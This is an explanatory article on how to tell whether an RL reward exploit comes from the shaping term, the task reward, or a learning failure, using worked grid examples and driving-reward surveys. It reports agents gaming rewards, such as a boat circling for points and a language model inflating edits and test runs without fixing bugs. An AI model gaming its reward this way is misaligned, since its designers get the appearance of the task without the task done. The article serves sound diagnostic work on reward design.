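# Telling whether a reward exploit comes from the shaping term or from the task reward

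## What does it mean to ask which part of the reward is at fault?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program, called an agent, to make a series of decisions. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated road, or a piece of software with a bug in it. Murphy (2024), in the book-length overview *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a cycle in which the agent chooses an action according to its policy, a rule that maps the current situation to an action, and the environment responds with a new observation. The aim is to find the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards, where a reward is a number that a formula, sensor or grader assigns to what has just happened. Many tasks come in episodes, which are runs with a beginning and an end, such as one race or one drive.

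The sum of the rewards over an episode is its return. Researchers usually discount it, so that a reward counts for less the later it comes:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. A reward of 10 that arrives seven steps later adds about 7 to the return at γ = 0.95 and the full 10 at γ = 1. An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return. Training searches for an optimal policy but often doesn't find one.

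The simplest way to define a task is to reward only success. Such a reward is sparse, meaning zero except at rare events, and agents learn from it slowly or not at all. *ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) gives the example of an agent rewarded for making a cup of coffee. To get that reward even once, the agent must first turn on the coffee maker, a difficult step that earns no reward by itself. So designers add rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. The base reward, or task reward, is the reward the designer takes to define the task. The shaping reward is whatever the designer adds to guide or speed up learning. The agent trains on the sum of the two, called the full reward.

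Shaping has had large successes, including agents for the strategy game Dota 2. But *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) points out that an agent can also pursue the shaping reward at the expense of the task reward, and do arbitrarily badly on the latter. In the classic case, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm (1998) rewarded an agent riding a simulated bicycle for moving closer to a goal. The agent learned to ride in circles around the goal, collecting the reward each time it approached without ever arriving (retold in Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, 2025).

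Behaviour of this kind is an exploit because it earns a high full return but does badly on the task metric, an independent measure of whether the agent did the job (such as whether the bicycle arrived) that is not used in training. One class of shaping reward is meant to rule out such cases. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that a shaping reward of the form F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) leaves the optimal policies unchanged under the conditions of their proof. Here s is the current state, s′ is the next state, and Φ is any function that gives each state a number, called its "potential".

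### Three causes of the same behaviour

An exploit can come from the shaping reward, from the task reward, or from training that never found the highest-scoring behavior under either reward. The agent's wrong behavior can look the same on video in all three cases.

The bicycle exploit comes from the shaping term, because circling beats riding to the goal only when the shaping reward is added. A base reward for arriving gives a circling rider nothing.

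A base flaw is a fault in the task reward itself, such that the exploit scores at least as well as the intended behaviour even without shaping. Osei (2026) deliberately built one in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*. A cleaning robot on a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt can either carry dirt to a disposal bin or cover it with a rug. The reward is a sensor's count of the cells that do not look dirty, so a covered cell counts as clean. Before training anything, Osei scripted two policies and ran both on 20 random layouts. The policy that always covered the dirt ended with a sensor count of 24.0 and no deliveries. The policy that carried dirt to the bin averaged a sensor count of 23.9 and 3.6 deliveries.

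Osei then trained a small neural network on the sensor reward plus a shaping reward of the potential-based form above. The network covered two patches, delivered none, and finished with a sensor count of 23. Removing the shaping term would have left the reward for covering patches unchanged, though an engineer who saw the run and knew about the term might well suspect it first.

Bugs in a simulator or a grader also count as faults in the task reward. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot that was meant to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The paper treats the robot's task as misspecified because its designer had made a false assumption about the simulator's physics. A grader that passes broken code has the same effect. The formula for the task reward may look correct, but the agent receives a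 high reward for the wrong behaviour, even after the designer removes every shaping term.

The remaining possibility is learning failure, in which the agent settles on bad behaviour that neither reward favours. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) gives a clear example from a teaching tool for undergraduates. The agent starts in one corner of a small grid. The goal, worth +10, is eight steps away in the opposite corner, each step costs 0.1, and two pits end the episode with −10. Students can edit these numbers. When they set the pits to +5, the agent ends up in a pit in all ten training runs. Although this looks like a reward exploit, the edited reward still favours the goal. At a discount of 0.95, the four-step trip to a pit returns about 4.0 and the eight-step trip to the goal returns 6.38. The agent reaches the nearby pit first, which ends the episode, so it seldom gets far enough to learn the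 goal's value.

With the pits at +20, going to a pit returns 16.86 and really is optimal. The agent again goes there in all ten runs. Going to a pit becomes optimal at a pit reward of 7.774. Jueng admits to first misreading the +5 case as reward hacking.

The +5 case shows that the line between a learning failure and a reward fault is less sharp than these definitions suggest. With the pits at their original −10, the same learning method reached the goal reliably, so the edit caused the trouble even though it did not make the pit optimal. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) contains a similar general result for policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy step by step towards higher reward. If a bad output earns more than the starting policy's average but less than the best output, training can stall around the bad output. One engineer could fix Jueng's +5 agent with more exploration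 and another by removing the +5, and each would have some claim to have found the cause. The definitions here go by what the reward makes optimal, because one can check that without arguing about causes.

### Why the repair depends on the answer

Someone who blames the shaping bonus for a flaw in the task reward will remove the bonus, retrain, and get the exploit back, perhaps more slowly. With the opposite mistake, they may spend weeks rewriting a sound task reward. Defining "reached the goal" more carefully would not have fixed the bicycle agent, for example, because its points came from the shaping bonus. Learning failures call for more exploration, a better starting policy or longer training. These remedies can do harm when the reward is at fault because, as Krakovna and colleagues note, a stronger learning algorithm may find an intricate exploit of a slightly wrong reward that a weaker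 one would have missed.

Osei's repair changed the task reward so that it penalized the agent for each patch covered and for any dirt it still held when the episode ended. Covering disappeared, and deliveries rose from none to two out of four. The repaired agent also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500 and learned partly from 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning, so the penalties may not account for all of the improvement. But the repair changed what the task reward rewarded, and no adjustment to the shaping could have replaced it.

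Finding the term at fault shows which term needs redesigning, but deleting that term may not produce a working agent. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training language models, describes a model with 14 billion parameters that was learning to fix software bugs. The pass-or-fail task reward gave every attempt in a group the same zero, so the model had no signal to learn from. Adding points for editing a file, running the tests and producing a diff (a record of changed lines) provided a signal, but the model then produced more edits, test runs and diffs without fixing any bugs. The shaping term caused this behavior, yet removing it would return training to all zeros, because the task reward was too hard for this model to earn.

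### What counts as the base is a choice

All of this assumes that someone can identify the base reward. The best-known reward exploit shows how much depends on this assumption.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, though most people think the goal is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing, and used the game in an internal benchmark for racing. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit them just as they reappeared. Despite catching fire, ramming other boats and going the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human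 players.

OpenAI presented this as a misspecified reward. Four years later, Krakovna and colleagues presented the same boat as an example of bad shaping. In their account, the intended goal was to finish the race, but the agent received a shaping reward for hitting the green blocks along the track, which made going in circles the optimal policy. Marklund and colleagues likewise treat the targets as an intermediate goal rewarded as if it were the final one.

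The two accounts agree on everything the boat did. They differ over the base:

- If the base reward is the game score, there is no shaping at all. Circling outscores finishing on the only reward there is, and the fault is a base flaw.
- If the base reward is a payment for finishing the race, the target points are an addition to it. Circling wins only because of them, and the fault is a shaping artifact.

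OpenAI's account describes the training run more literally, since the reward was the score and included no separate payment for finishing. Krakovna and colleagues compare the boat's behavior with a base reward that a careful designer would have written but nobody did. Their reading is reasonable because it matches what people wanted from the boat, but it changes the repair. An engineer who accepts it and only removes the faulty "shaping" leaves the agent with no reward at all, so the repair also has to add a reward for finishing.

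The boat's behavior can even be read as a success. Krakovna and colleagues observe that when researchers use games to benchmark learning algorithms, the goal is to see whether the algorithm can achieve the given objective, and a loophole is as good a way to achieve it as any other. On that view, the score, on which the boat did well, is both the base reward and the task metric.

Nobody can say whether an exploit comes from the shaping or the task reward until someone has decided which terms belong to the task reward. That decision should come before looking at the exploit, because otherwise it is easy to put the faulty term in whichever category makes the rest of the design look sound. Some terms are easy to place, such as a reward for arriving, which measures an outcome, or a reward for keeping to the middle of the lane, which is a hint about how to get there. Textbooks, including Sutton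 and Barto's, usually advise rewarding what one wants achieved and leaving out one's ideas about how to achieve it.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, offer a way to classify the less obvious terms. If the people a car serves care about both fuel cost and collisions, an agent that brakes and accelerates gently to save fuel gives up a little of one real good for another. With correct weights, that trade can only raise the total value to those people. By contrast, an agent that optimises hard for lane-keeping can give up things people care about for something nobody wanted for its own sake. A term that can increase while the total value falls belongs with the shaping. The test depends on having the weights right, which is a large assumption in driving, but it turns a dispute about labels into a question about what the stakeholders value.

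### How often designers leave the two mixed together

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they had found at a leading robotics or machine-learning venue when the survey began and some from respected venues more focused on driving. They judged that 13 clearly included shaping in their reward functions and that another 2 arguably did. They acknowledge that this judgement is partly subjective because most of the papers never discuss shaping, but the examples are fairly plain. Various papers rewarded staying near the centre of the lane, passing other vehicles, not changing lanes, or steering straight at all times. Each behaviour is sensible on most roads but bad on some. For example, a penalty for changing lanes also discourages moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

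The survey examined 10 of the 19 papers closely, usually through detailed correspondence with their authors, and 8 of those 10 clearly used reward shaping. None of the 8 explicitly distinguished the true reward from the shaping terms or discussed whether shaping might change the optimal policy. Two acknowledged using shaping, and one of those two discussed the side effect: its cars did not drive the best line, partly because the reward encouraged them to stay in the middle of the track.

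Knox and colleagues explain why mixing the terms makes later diagnosis much harder. Only 3 of the 8 papers reported return, and most compared their trained policies on other measures, such as collisions. When a car crashes often and its return isn't reported, a reader cannot tell whether the learning algorithm failed to maximise the reward (a learning failure) or succeeded in maximising a wrong reward (a reward fault).

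The habit probably has to do with how people write these rewards. When Knox and colleagues asked about the design process, all 8 research teams that replied (not exactly the teams behind the same 8 papers) described some version of trial and error. They wrote down a weighted sum of terms, trained an agent, looked at what it did, adjusted the weights or the terms, and repeated this until the driving looked satisfactory. Afterwards, there may be nobody who can say which terms define good driving and which were added to fix a problem with an early agent, such as not leaving the kerb.

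They advise defining the true reward separately from any shaping reward and reporting the return for each. Where possible, the true return should be equivalent to the main measure by which designers judge their trained policies. They also recommend shaping methods that come with a guarantee, such as the potential-based form, and describe tests that compare the returns of a good and a bad drive. The survey covers one field and its papers are now several years old, so its proportions are weak evidence of current practice elsewhere. The advice takes almost no effort to follow when a project starts, but much more later, when someone has to reconstruct a base reward from a list of tuned weights.

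### What the formal definitions leave out

One might hope that the theory of reward hacking would already contain the distinction. It mostly does not. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition, and it compares two whole reward functions, a true reward and the proxy that stands in for it. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under one reward and J₂(π) for its expected return under the other. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

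J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, some change of policy raises one reward and lowers the other. In their example, a robot cleans a house with three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 on the proxy and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, but the owner would prefer the bedroom and kitchen. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, no such pair of choices exists, although the kitchen still goes unrewarded.

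Skalse and colleagues show that over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose at random among actions), two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant. Nearly every imperfect reward is therefore hackable, shaped or not, so the label cannot single out the shaping term. The definition also treats the two rewards symmetrically, so it does not show which of them is wrong. Finally, it concerns whether certain pairs of policies exist, not which policy training produced. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that knowing a pair of rewards is hackable does not tell us whether the resulting policy performs well or badly.

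Other definitions are tied more closely to a particular agent. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes one by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, which starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy. Hacking occurs when the optimal policy for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, uses the gap between true and proxy reward on a given output. Both definitions treat the proxy as a single object, so if it is a sum of six terms, they can establish that the sum leads the agent astray but not which term is responsible.

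Marklund and colleagues come closest to addressing this question. They study proxy rewards that combine the true reward with a state's value, meaning the reward a good policy can expect from that state onward. This is a fair model of naive shaping, where a designer rewards the agent for reaching promising states. Their example has three states: a waiting state with reward 0, a stepping stone with reward −1, and a goal with a large reward, after which the agent returns to the waiting state.

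Suppose the goal gives a reward of 20 and the agent's attempts to leave the waiting state succeed one time in a hundred. Always heading for the goal earns about 0.19 per step on average, and sitting on the stepping stone for ever earns −1, the worst possible result. Adding a bonus of 2 for being on the stepping stone raises these averages to about 0.21 and 1, so the agent that maximises the new reward sits there. Marklund and colleagues prove that when the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit, even a slight blend of this kind is enough to produce the worst policy.

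The fault is easy to locate here because the example starts with a true reward and adds only the bonus. None of the eight driving papers specifies a true reward to start from.

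## Which comparison would settle it?

Once a designer has written down the base reward separately, finding the faulty part requires comparing the exploit with a reference policy that does the job as intended. The reference can be a human's recorded runs, a hand-written script, or an earlier agent that behaved well. It must beat the exploit on the task metric but need not be optimal.

Engineers already use a simpler comparison to tell a bad reward from a failed training run. Ng (2018), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, calls it the Optimization Verification test. His example is a helicopter that learns to land with its engine off and lands more roughly than a human pilot. If the reward function scores the pilot's landing higher, it ranks the two correctly, and the learning algorithm has failed to find the better landing. If the pilot's landing scores the same or lower, the reward is at fault.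 In *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, Ng first checks the simulator, which is wrong if the controller flies well in simulation but badly in the air.

Ng's test treats the reward as a single number, so it can't separate a shaping artifact from a base flaw. Scoring both policies on the base reward as well as the full reward can. Because a return is a sum, every policy satisfies

full return = base return + shaping return

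as long as all three use the same discount. The exploit can therefore lead on the full return while trailing on the base return, and in that case the shaping reward must supply the difference.

| Exploit's base return, compared with the reference | Exploit's full return, compared with the reference | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | Higher | Shaping artifact |
| Higher | Higher | Base flaw |
| Lower | Lower | Learning failure |
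| Equal | Higher, equal or lower | The task reward is indifferent, and the shaping or the course of training decides |
| Higher | Lower | Base flaw that the shaping hides |

When an exploit and the intended behaviour tie on base return, the designer has usually left something out of the base reward. Knox and colleagues point out that a reward that omits an attribute is indifferent to it. If a reward depends only on progress towards the destination, a violent drive and a smooth one over the same route get the same undiscounted return. A tie counts as a base flaw because, without shaping, the agent still has no reason to choose the intended behaviour. A different shaping reward might push the agent the right way, but the lasting fix is to add the missing attribute to the base. Osei's cleaning robot came close to a tie because its sensor scored covered dirt and removed dirt almost the same.

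If training stalls early, an agent trained on the full return can show an exploit that has a higher base return but a lower full return. A designer may also think of such an exploit before any agent has found it. More training may make the behaviour go away, but the flaw stays in the base reward and matters as soon as somebody reduces the shaping. Some designers do this on purpose, until only the base reward is left. Knox and colleagues suggest, for example, that a driving agent could start with a small collision penalty that rises to its true weight as the driving improves.

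### A worked example

Suppose an agent has to cross a grid to a goal square. Reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the episode, and the shortest route takes 20 steps. The designer adds a bonus of 0.02 for every forward step to keep the agent moving. Turning takes no time, and an episode that never reaches the goal stops after 640 steps. The discount factor is 0.99.

An agent that takes the shortest route collects the goal reward on step 20, so its base return is 0.99¹⁹, or about 0.83. Its bonuses add up to

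0.02 × (1 − 0.99²⁰) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 0.36,

which makes a full return of 1.19. An agent that circles until time runs out has a base return of 0, and its bonuses add up to

0.02 × (1 − 0.99⁶⁴⁰) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 2.00.

Circling wins on full return, 2.00 to 1.19, and loses on base return, 0 to 0.83. It is a shaping artifact.

The diagnosis depends on the size of the bonus. For a bonus b, finishing returns about 0.83 + 18.2b and circling about 99.8b, so the two are equal at b ≈ 0.0101. Below that, finishing returns more. An agent that enters the goal earns 1 but gives up all later bonuses, which are worth about γb/(1 − γ) when the time limit is far away. Those bonuses are worth more than 1 when b is greater than (1 − γ)/γ, however far away the goal is, so a designer can check a bonus of this kind by computing that ratio.

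The discount matters just as much. At γ = 0.9, circling returns 0.20 and finishing returns 0.31, because an agent that discounts so steeply gets almost nothing from bonuses beyond the first few dozen steps. Circling no longer returns more than finishing, although neither reward has changed. If an agent trained at 0.9 still circles, the cause is a learning failure. With no discount, circling returns 12.8 and finishing returns 1.4.

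The result of the comparison can depend on the discount. In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox explains that reinforcement learning today tends to use two. The problem's discount determines how to calculate return when judging a policy. The algorithm's discount is a setting that helps keep training stable, and it is usually 0.99 or less in the deep-learning papers he has seen. He advises leaving the problem undiscounted when a task comes in episodes. The algorithm's discount is the right one for explaining what an agent did, and the problem's discount is the right one for judging whether the reward describes the task. The two can give different answers. With a bonus of 0.005 in the grid task, circling beats finishing by 3.2 to 1.1 without discounting, but loses by 0.50 to 0.92 at a discount of 0.99. An agent trained at 0.99 would have no reason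 to circle, but the reward would still be a poor description of the task.

Now suppose that the goal sensor is faulty, and that the agent can trip it from a square five steps from the start. Tripping it earns the goal reward and ends the episode. The base return is 0.99⁴, or 0.96, against 0.83 for really reaching the goal, so this exploit is a base flaw. These are the returns for the three policies at a discount of 0.99:

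| Policy | Base return | Full return with a bonus of 0.02 | Full return with a bonus of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal on step 20 | 0.83 | 1.19 | 0.92 |
| Circle for 640 steps | 0 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Trip the sensor on step 5 | 0.96 | 1.06 | 0.99 |

With the larger bonus, tripping the sensor earns less than finishing because the episode ends before the agent has collected many bonuses, so the shaping hides the flaw. If a designer sees the agent circling, correctly blames the bonus, and cuts it to 0.005, the agent's best policy will then be to trip the sensor. The designer could easily but mistakenly conclude that the smaller bonus caused the new exploit.

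### What one reference policy can prove

If one intended policy earns a higher base return than the exploit, the exploit is not optimal for the base reward, and no further search can change that. A flaw in the base reward is harder to establish, because it requires showing that no intended policy earns more base return than the exploit. One reference policy cannot show this, since an untried one may do better.

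Suppose the faulty sensor takes 30 steps to trip instead of 5, so the exploit earns a base return of 0.75. The shortest route to the goal earns 0.83, so an agent that maximises the base reward would go to the goal. But if the only reference is a clumsy agent that reaches the goal on step 50 and earns 0.61, the exploit comes out ahead, and the base reward wrongly appears to be flawed.

The comparison with the clumsy agent shows that the base reward ranks a dishonest run above an honest one. That ranking is an error, and under Ng's test the engineer would work on the reward. An agent may also settle on tripping the sensor because it never finds the shortest route, as Jueng's agents settled for a nearby pit. But the error doesn't make the exploit optimal. To show that it is optimal, the engineer needs an upper limit on what any intended policy can earn. This limit is easy to find in the grid,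 where no policy can reach the goal in fewer than 20 steps. In larger tasks, finding it may require solving or training for the best policy under the base reward.

The same caution applies to the full return, because a reference can beat one exploit while the same reward may favour another. With the 5-step sensor and a bonus of 0.02, an agent that trips the sensor has a full return of 1.06, against 1.19 for finishing. More training would lead the agent towards circling, which returns 2.00, rather than towards finishing.

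The definition of "intended" must also include the time taken to reach the goal, or the comparison won't work. In the grid task, an agent can earn about 0.002 more of the full reward than it would by circling for the whole episode if it circles for 639 steps and enters the goal on the last step. If the task metric measures only whether the agent arrived, this agent succeeds every time.

In most real tasks returns vary from one episode to the next, so both policies should be run from the same set of starting states. The episodes should also be examined separately before they are averaged. Ng recommends this for speech recognition, where a system searches for the sentence with the highest score. For each transcription error, engineers can check whether the correct sentence scored higher than the wrong one, which shows whether the search or the scoring function was at fault. If 95 percent of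 the errors come from the scoring function, even a perfect search would remove only about 5 percent of them. An agent can likewise circle on some layouts because of the bonus and fail on others because it never learned the route, and a single average would combine the two kinds of failure.

### Rescoring saved runs

None of these comparisons requires retraining. If the engineer has saved the states and actions from each run, they can apply the base reward and the full reward to the same runs and add up the results. There is a compact way to store what is needed when the reward is a weighted sum of terms. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, represent a trajectory, meaning the sequence of states and actions in one run, by the discounted total of each reward feature:

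Φ = φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …

Here φₜ is the list of feature values at step t. The return for any set of weights w is w · Φ, the sum of each weight times its feature's total. In the grid task, the totals for the goal reward and the discounted number of forward steps are (0.83, 18.2) for the shortest route and (0, 99.8) for circling. Setting the second weight to 0 gives the base return. Trying a hundred different bonuses takes a hundred small multiplications per run.

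The totals already include the discount, so trying a different one requires the values for each step. Rescoring also has to use the rewards the agent actually received. Knox warns that some learning algorithms clip rewards to a fixed range. For example, if a reward gives −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for arriving, clipping it to between −1 and 1 makes the collision penalty the same size as the arrival reward. An engineer who rescored the runs with the original formula would conclude that the agent had failed to learn.

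Retraining may be less convincing than it seems, because its results depend on the learner as well as the reward. Knox describes experiments with a small test task called Hungry-Thirsty, in which an agent on a grid has to find food and water and spend as much time as possible not hungry. Researchers ranked a set of reward functions by how well agents trained on them performed, and the rankings hardly agreed across learning algorithms and settings. In a related study, 68 percent of the practitioners who designed rewards for this task overfitted them to the learner they were using. One practitioner tried a reward that scored 138,092 with a standard algorithm but eventually chose one that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm.

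Comparing returns avoids this problem because no learner is involved, but for the same reason it cannot predict what a new agent will do. If the engineer changes a weight and the reference now scores higher than the old exploit, the change has fixed that exploit, but a new agent may find another one that isn't in the saved runs.

### Runs that people can rank

Sometimes there is no reference policy to compare with, perhaps because nobody has built an agent that can do the job, but it may still be easy to say which of two outcomes is better. Knox and colleagues test whether the trajectory that people agree is better also has the higher return. The trajectories can be hypothetical. In one example, they compare a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked.

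They could estimate both returns for 9 of the 10 driving papers they examined closely, and the crash had the higher return in 7 of those 9. They used undiscounted returns, although nearly all the papers trained with a discount, so the result shows a fault in how the rewards describe driving, but not necessarily what the trained cars would have done.

The cause is usually that the rewards for progress or speed add up to more than the penalty for crashing. Knox's slides show a car that gets +1 for each of four stretches of progress and then −1 for crashing, for a total of +3, while a parked car gets 0. One published reward that he reproduces gives a car up to 1 point per step for speed and subtracts 10 for a collision, so eleven steps at top speed outweigh the penalty for a crash.

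This test can show which part of the reward is at fault only if we run it on both the base reward and the full reward. If the base reward in Knox's example consists only of the crash penalty and a bonus for arriving, then the crashing car has a base return of −1 and the parked car has 0. The base reward ranks them correctly and the progress bonuses reverse the order, so the fault is a shaping artifact. If the designer had counted progress as part of the task, the same numbers would show a flaw in the base reward, and the fix would be a larger crash penalty. Knox and colleagues had to score each reward as a whole, so the count of 7 out of 9 doesn't show how many of the failures come from shaping.

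A reward can correctly rank crashing below staying parked and still be dangerous, because a policy produces a mixture of outcomes. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives a driving example in which a successful drive returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and crashing returns −50. A car that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes the other 10% has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is higher than the return for staying parked, even though most people would rather leave the car parked.

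Knox and colleagues measure this kind of error by finding the success rate p at which the reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked:

return(parked) = p × return(success) + (1 − p) × return(crash).

With returns of 10, 0 and −50, p is 5/6, so driving has the higher expected return as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six. They converted the same quantity to kilometres per collision for nine driving rewards and compared it with rough estimates for human drivers. None of the nine required a car to drive more safely than a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17, although one was for a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply. This test also works on the base reward alone, where it can find a flaw that comparing single trajectories would miss.

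### Changing only the bad part of a run

A reference policy may differ from the exploit in many ways unrelated to the fault, such as taking another route or moving more smoothly. Knox and colleagues suggest a tighter comparison for a bad behaviour that has already appeared in a trained agent. They change the observed trajectory just enough to remove the behaviour, then compare the returns of the original and edited versions. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole.

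Suppose an agent in the grid task walks towards the goal, makes a 40-step loop on the way, and arrives on step 60. The minimal correction is to cut out the loop, which brings the arrival forward to step 20. The run with the loop has a base return of 0.55 and a full return of 1.46, while the corrected run has 0.83 and 1.19. The loop lowers the base return by 0.27 and adds 0.54 in bonuses. Everything else about the two runs is the same, so the higher full return must come from the bonus.

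This comparison is useful for exploits that only waste part of an episode. The agent in this example reaches the goal every time, so the exploit doesn't show up in its success rate. Knox and colleagues note that such subtle loopholes are harder to find by watching the agent than ones that ruin its performance.

The corrected copy can be hard to make. Cutting a loop out of a grid run is easy because the agent ends the loop where it began. Removing a swerve from a driving run is harder because the other cars might have reacted differently, so everything after that point has to come from a simulator or a guess. If the agent could not physically have carried out the correction, the comparison doesn't show whether it had a better choice.

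### Scoring a whole ranking

With more than a few trajectories, the designer can compare entire rankings. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues propose a score for this called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks some trajectories, or some pairs of them, and the reward function ranks the same ones by return. The coefficient is a standard measure of agreement between rankings, Kendall's tau-b:

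(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number that they put in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. The driving example has four items to rank: the successful drive, the parked car, the car that crashes one time in ten, and the certain crash. Of the six pairs they make, the rankings differ only on the risky car and the parked one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

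The coefficient can also compare the base reward with the full reward directly, without anyone having to rank trajectories. If the shaping is potential-based, both rewards put the trajectories in the same order and the coefficient is 1. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues prove this for tasks that never end, provided that the trajectories share the same distribution of starting states. Under those conditions, the shaping shifts every expected return by the same amount. A coefficient below 1 means that the shaping has changed the order of some trajectories. A person's ranking is still needed to find out whether the base reward had the right order.

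Two small user studies tested whether the coefficient helps people. In the study by Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty. Everyone could see a ranking of 12 trajectories that stood in for an expert's. With only the reward functions and this ranking, they picked the reward that trained better agents 65 percent of the time. With the coefficient they did so 93 percent of the time, and 95 percent with a chart comparing the rankings as well. Their average rating of mental workload fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale. The ranking came from the task metric itself, so it was correct by construction, and the study did not count the time a real expert would need to produce one.

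In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) had eleven practitioners tune the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. One of the researchers acted as the expert and judged pairs of video clips, 15 of which the participants could watch. Five participants saw the return of each clip under their current weights, which is the simplest form of rescoring. The other six saw the same returns and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. Agents trained on the finished rewards landed on the pad in 63 percent of runs for the group with the coefficient and 20 percent for the group without it. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but with groups of five and six people the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so its size is very uncertain. Tuning also remained slow,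 averaging 44 revisions with the coefficient and 50 without it.

Both studies measured whether people ended up with a better reward, but neither asked them which term was at fault. The coefficient has a weakness for that purpose because it weights every pair of trajectories equally, whereas an agent looks for the trajectory with the highest return. If a reward ranks 500 trajectories perfectly except for one exploit, which it puts first instead of last, the coefficient is still 0.992. With 12 trajectories, the same mistake would lower it to 0.67. A designer who suspects an exploit therefore needs to look at the pairs that contain it. Two participants in the Hungry-Thirsty study similarly complained that the score alone was too aggregated to help them decide.

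The choice of trajectories matters for the same reason, since a set without the exploit cannot be used to detect that the reward favours it. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues collected theirs from agents partly trained on different reward functions, to vary the behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used 500 trajectories from an agent at various stages of training on the true reward. This is a reasonable way to get runs of varying quality, but such an agent has no incentive to exploit a different reward, so the set probably contains few exploits.

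Other researchers use the coefficient to screen or evaluate rewards. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a language model writes many candidate rewards for a racing game, and the system scores them against stored preferences and trains agents only on the best few. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) uses the coefficient to check how closely a learned reward matches the one built into the environment.

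A designer who lacks suitable runs can make up the comparisons. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, construct pairs of hypothetical outcomes and ask a person which they would rather have, choosing each pair to narrow down the possible weights as fast as they can. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do something similar, but let the two trajectories differ in at most two features to make the choice easier. Both methods are for designing rewards, but the same kind of question can show whether a term belongs to the task. In the grid task, one could ask a person to choose between two runs that both reach the goal on step 60, one with 60 forward steps and one with 30 forward steps and 30 spent standing still. Someone who only wants the agent to arrive will have no preference, but the forward bonus gives the first run more reward. If the person does prefer the first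 run, perhaps because standing still blocks a corridor, then the bonus measures something they want, and some of it belongs in the base reward.

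## Can the formula of the shaping term settle the question?

Sometimes an engineer can rule out the shaping reward without running the agent, just by examining its formula. A potential-based shaping reward, F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), adds almost nothing that depends on the agent's choices, because nearly all of its terms cancel. Over three steps, the discounted shaping rewards are:

- γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
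- γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The agent gains the potential of a state when it enters and loses it when it leaves. Both amounts carry the same discount, so they cancel, and the three lines add up to γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). Over n steps,

shaping return = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy. If the task never ends, the discount is below 1, and the potential is bounded, the other term shrinks to zero. Every policy's full return is then its base return minus Φ(s₀), so the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Because the shift is equal for every policy, as Ng and colleagues showed, a policy that falls 0.1 short of the best full return also falls 0.1 short of the best base return.

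An exploit and a reference policy that start in the same state therefore have the same shaping return, so the shaping can't give the exploit a higher total return. That leaves a flaw in the task reward or a learning failure as the cause.

### Testing a loop

Designers often write a bonus without thinking of a potential, so the engineer has to find out whether some potential would produce the same rewards. The easiest place to look is a loop, where the agent returns to the state it started from.

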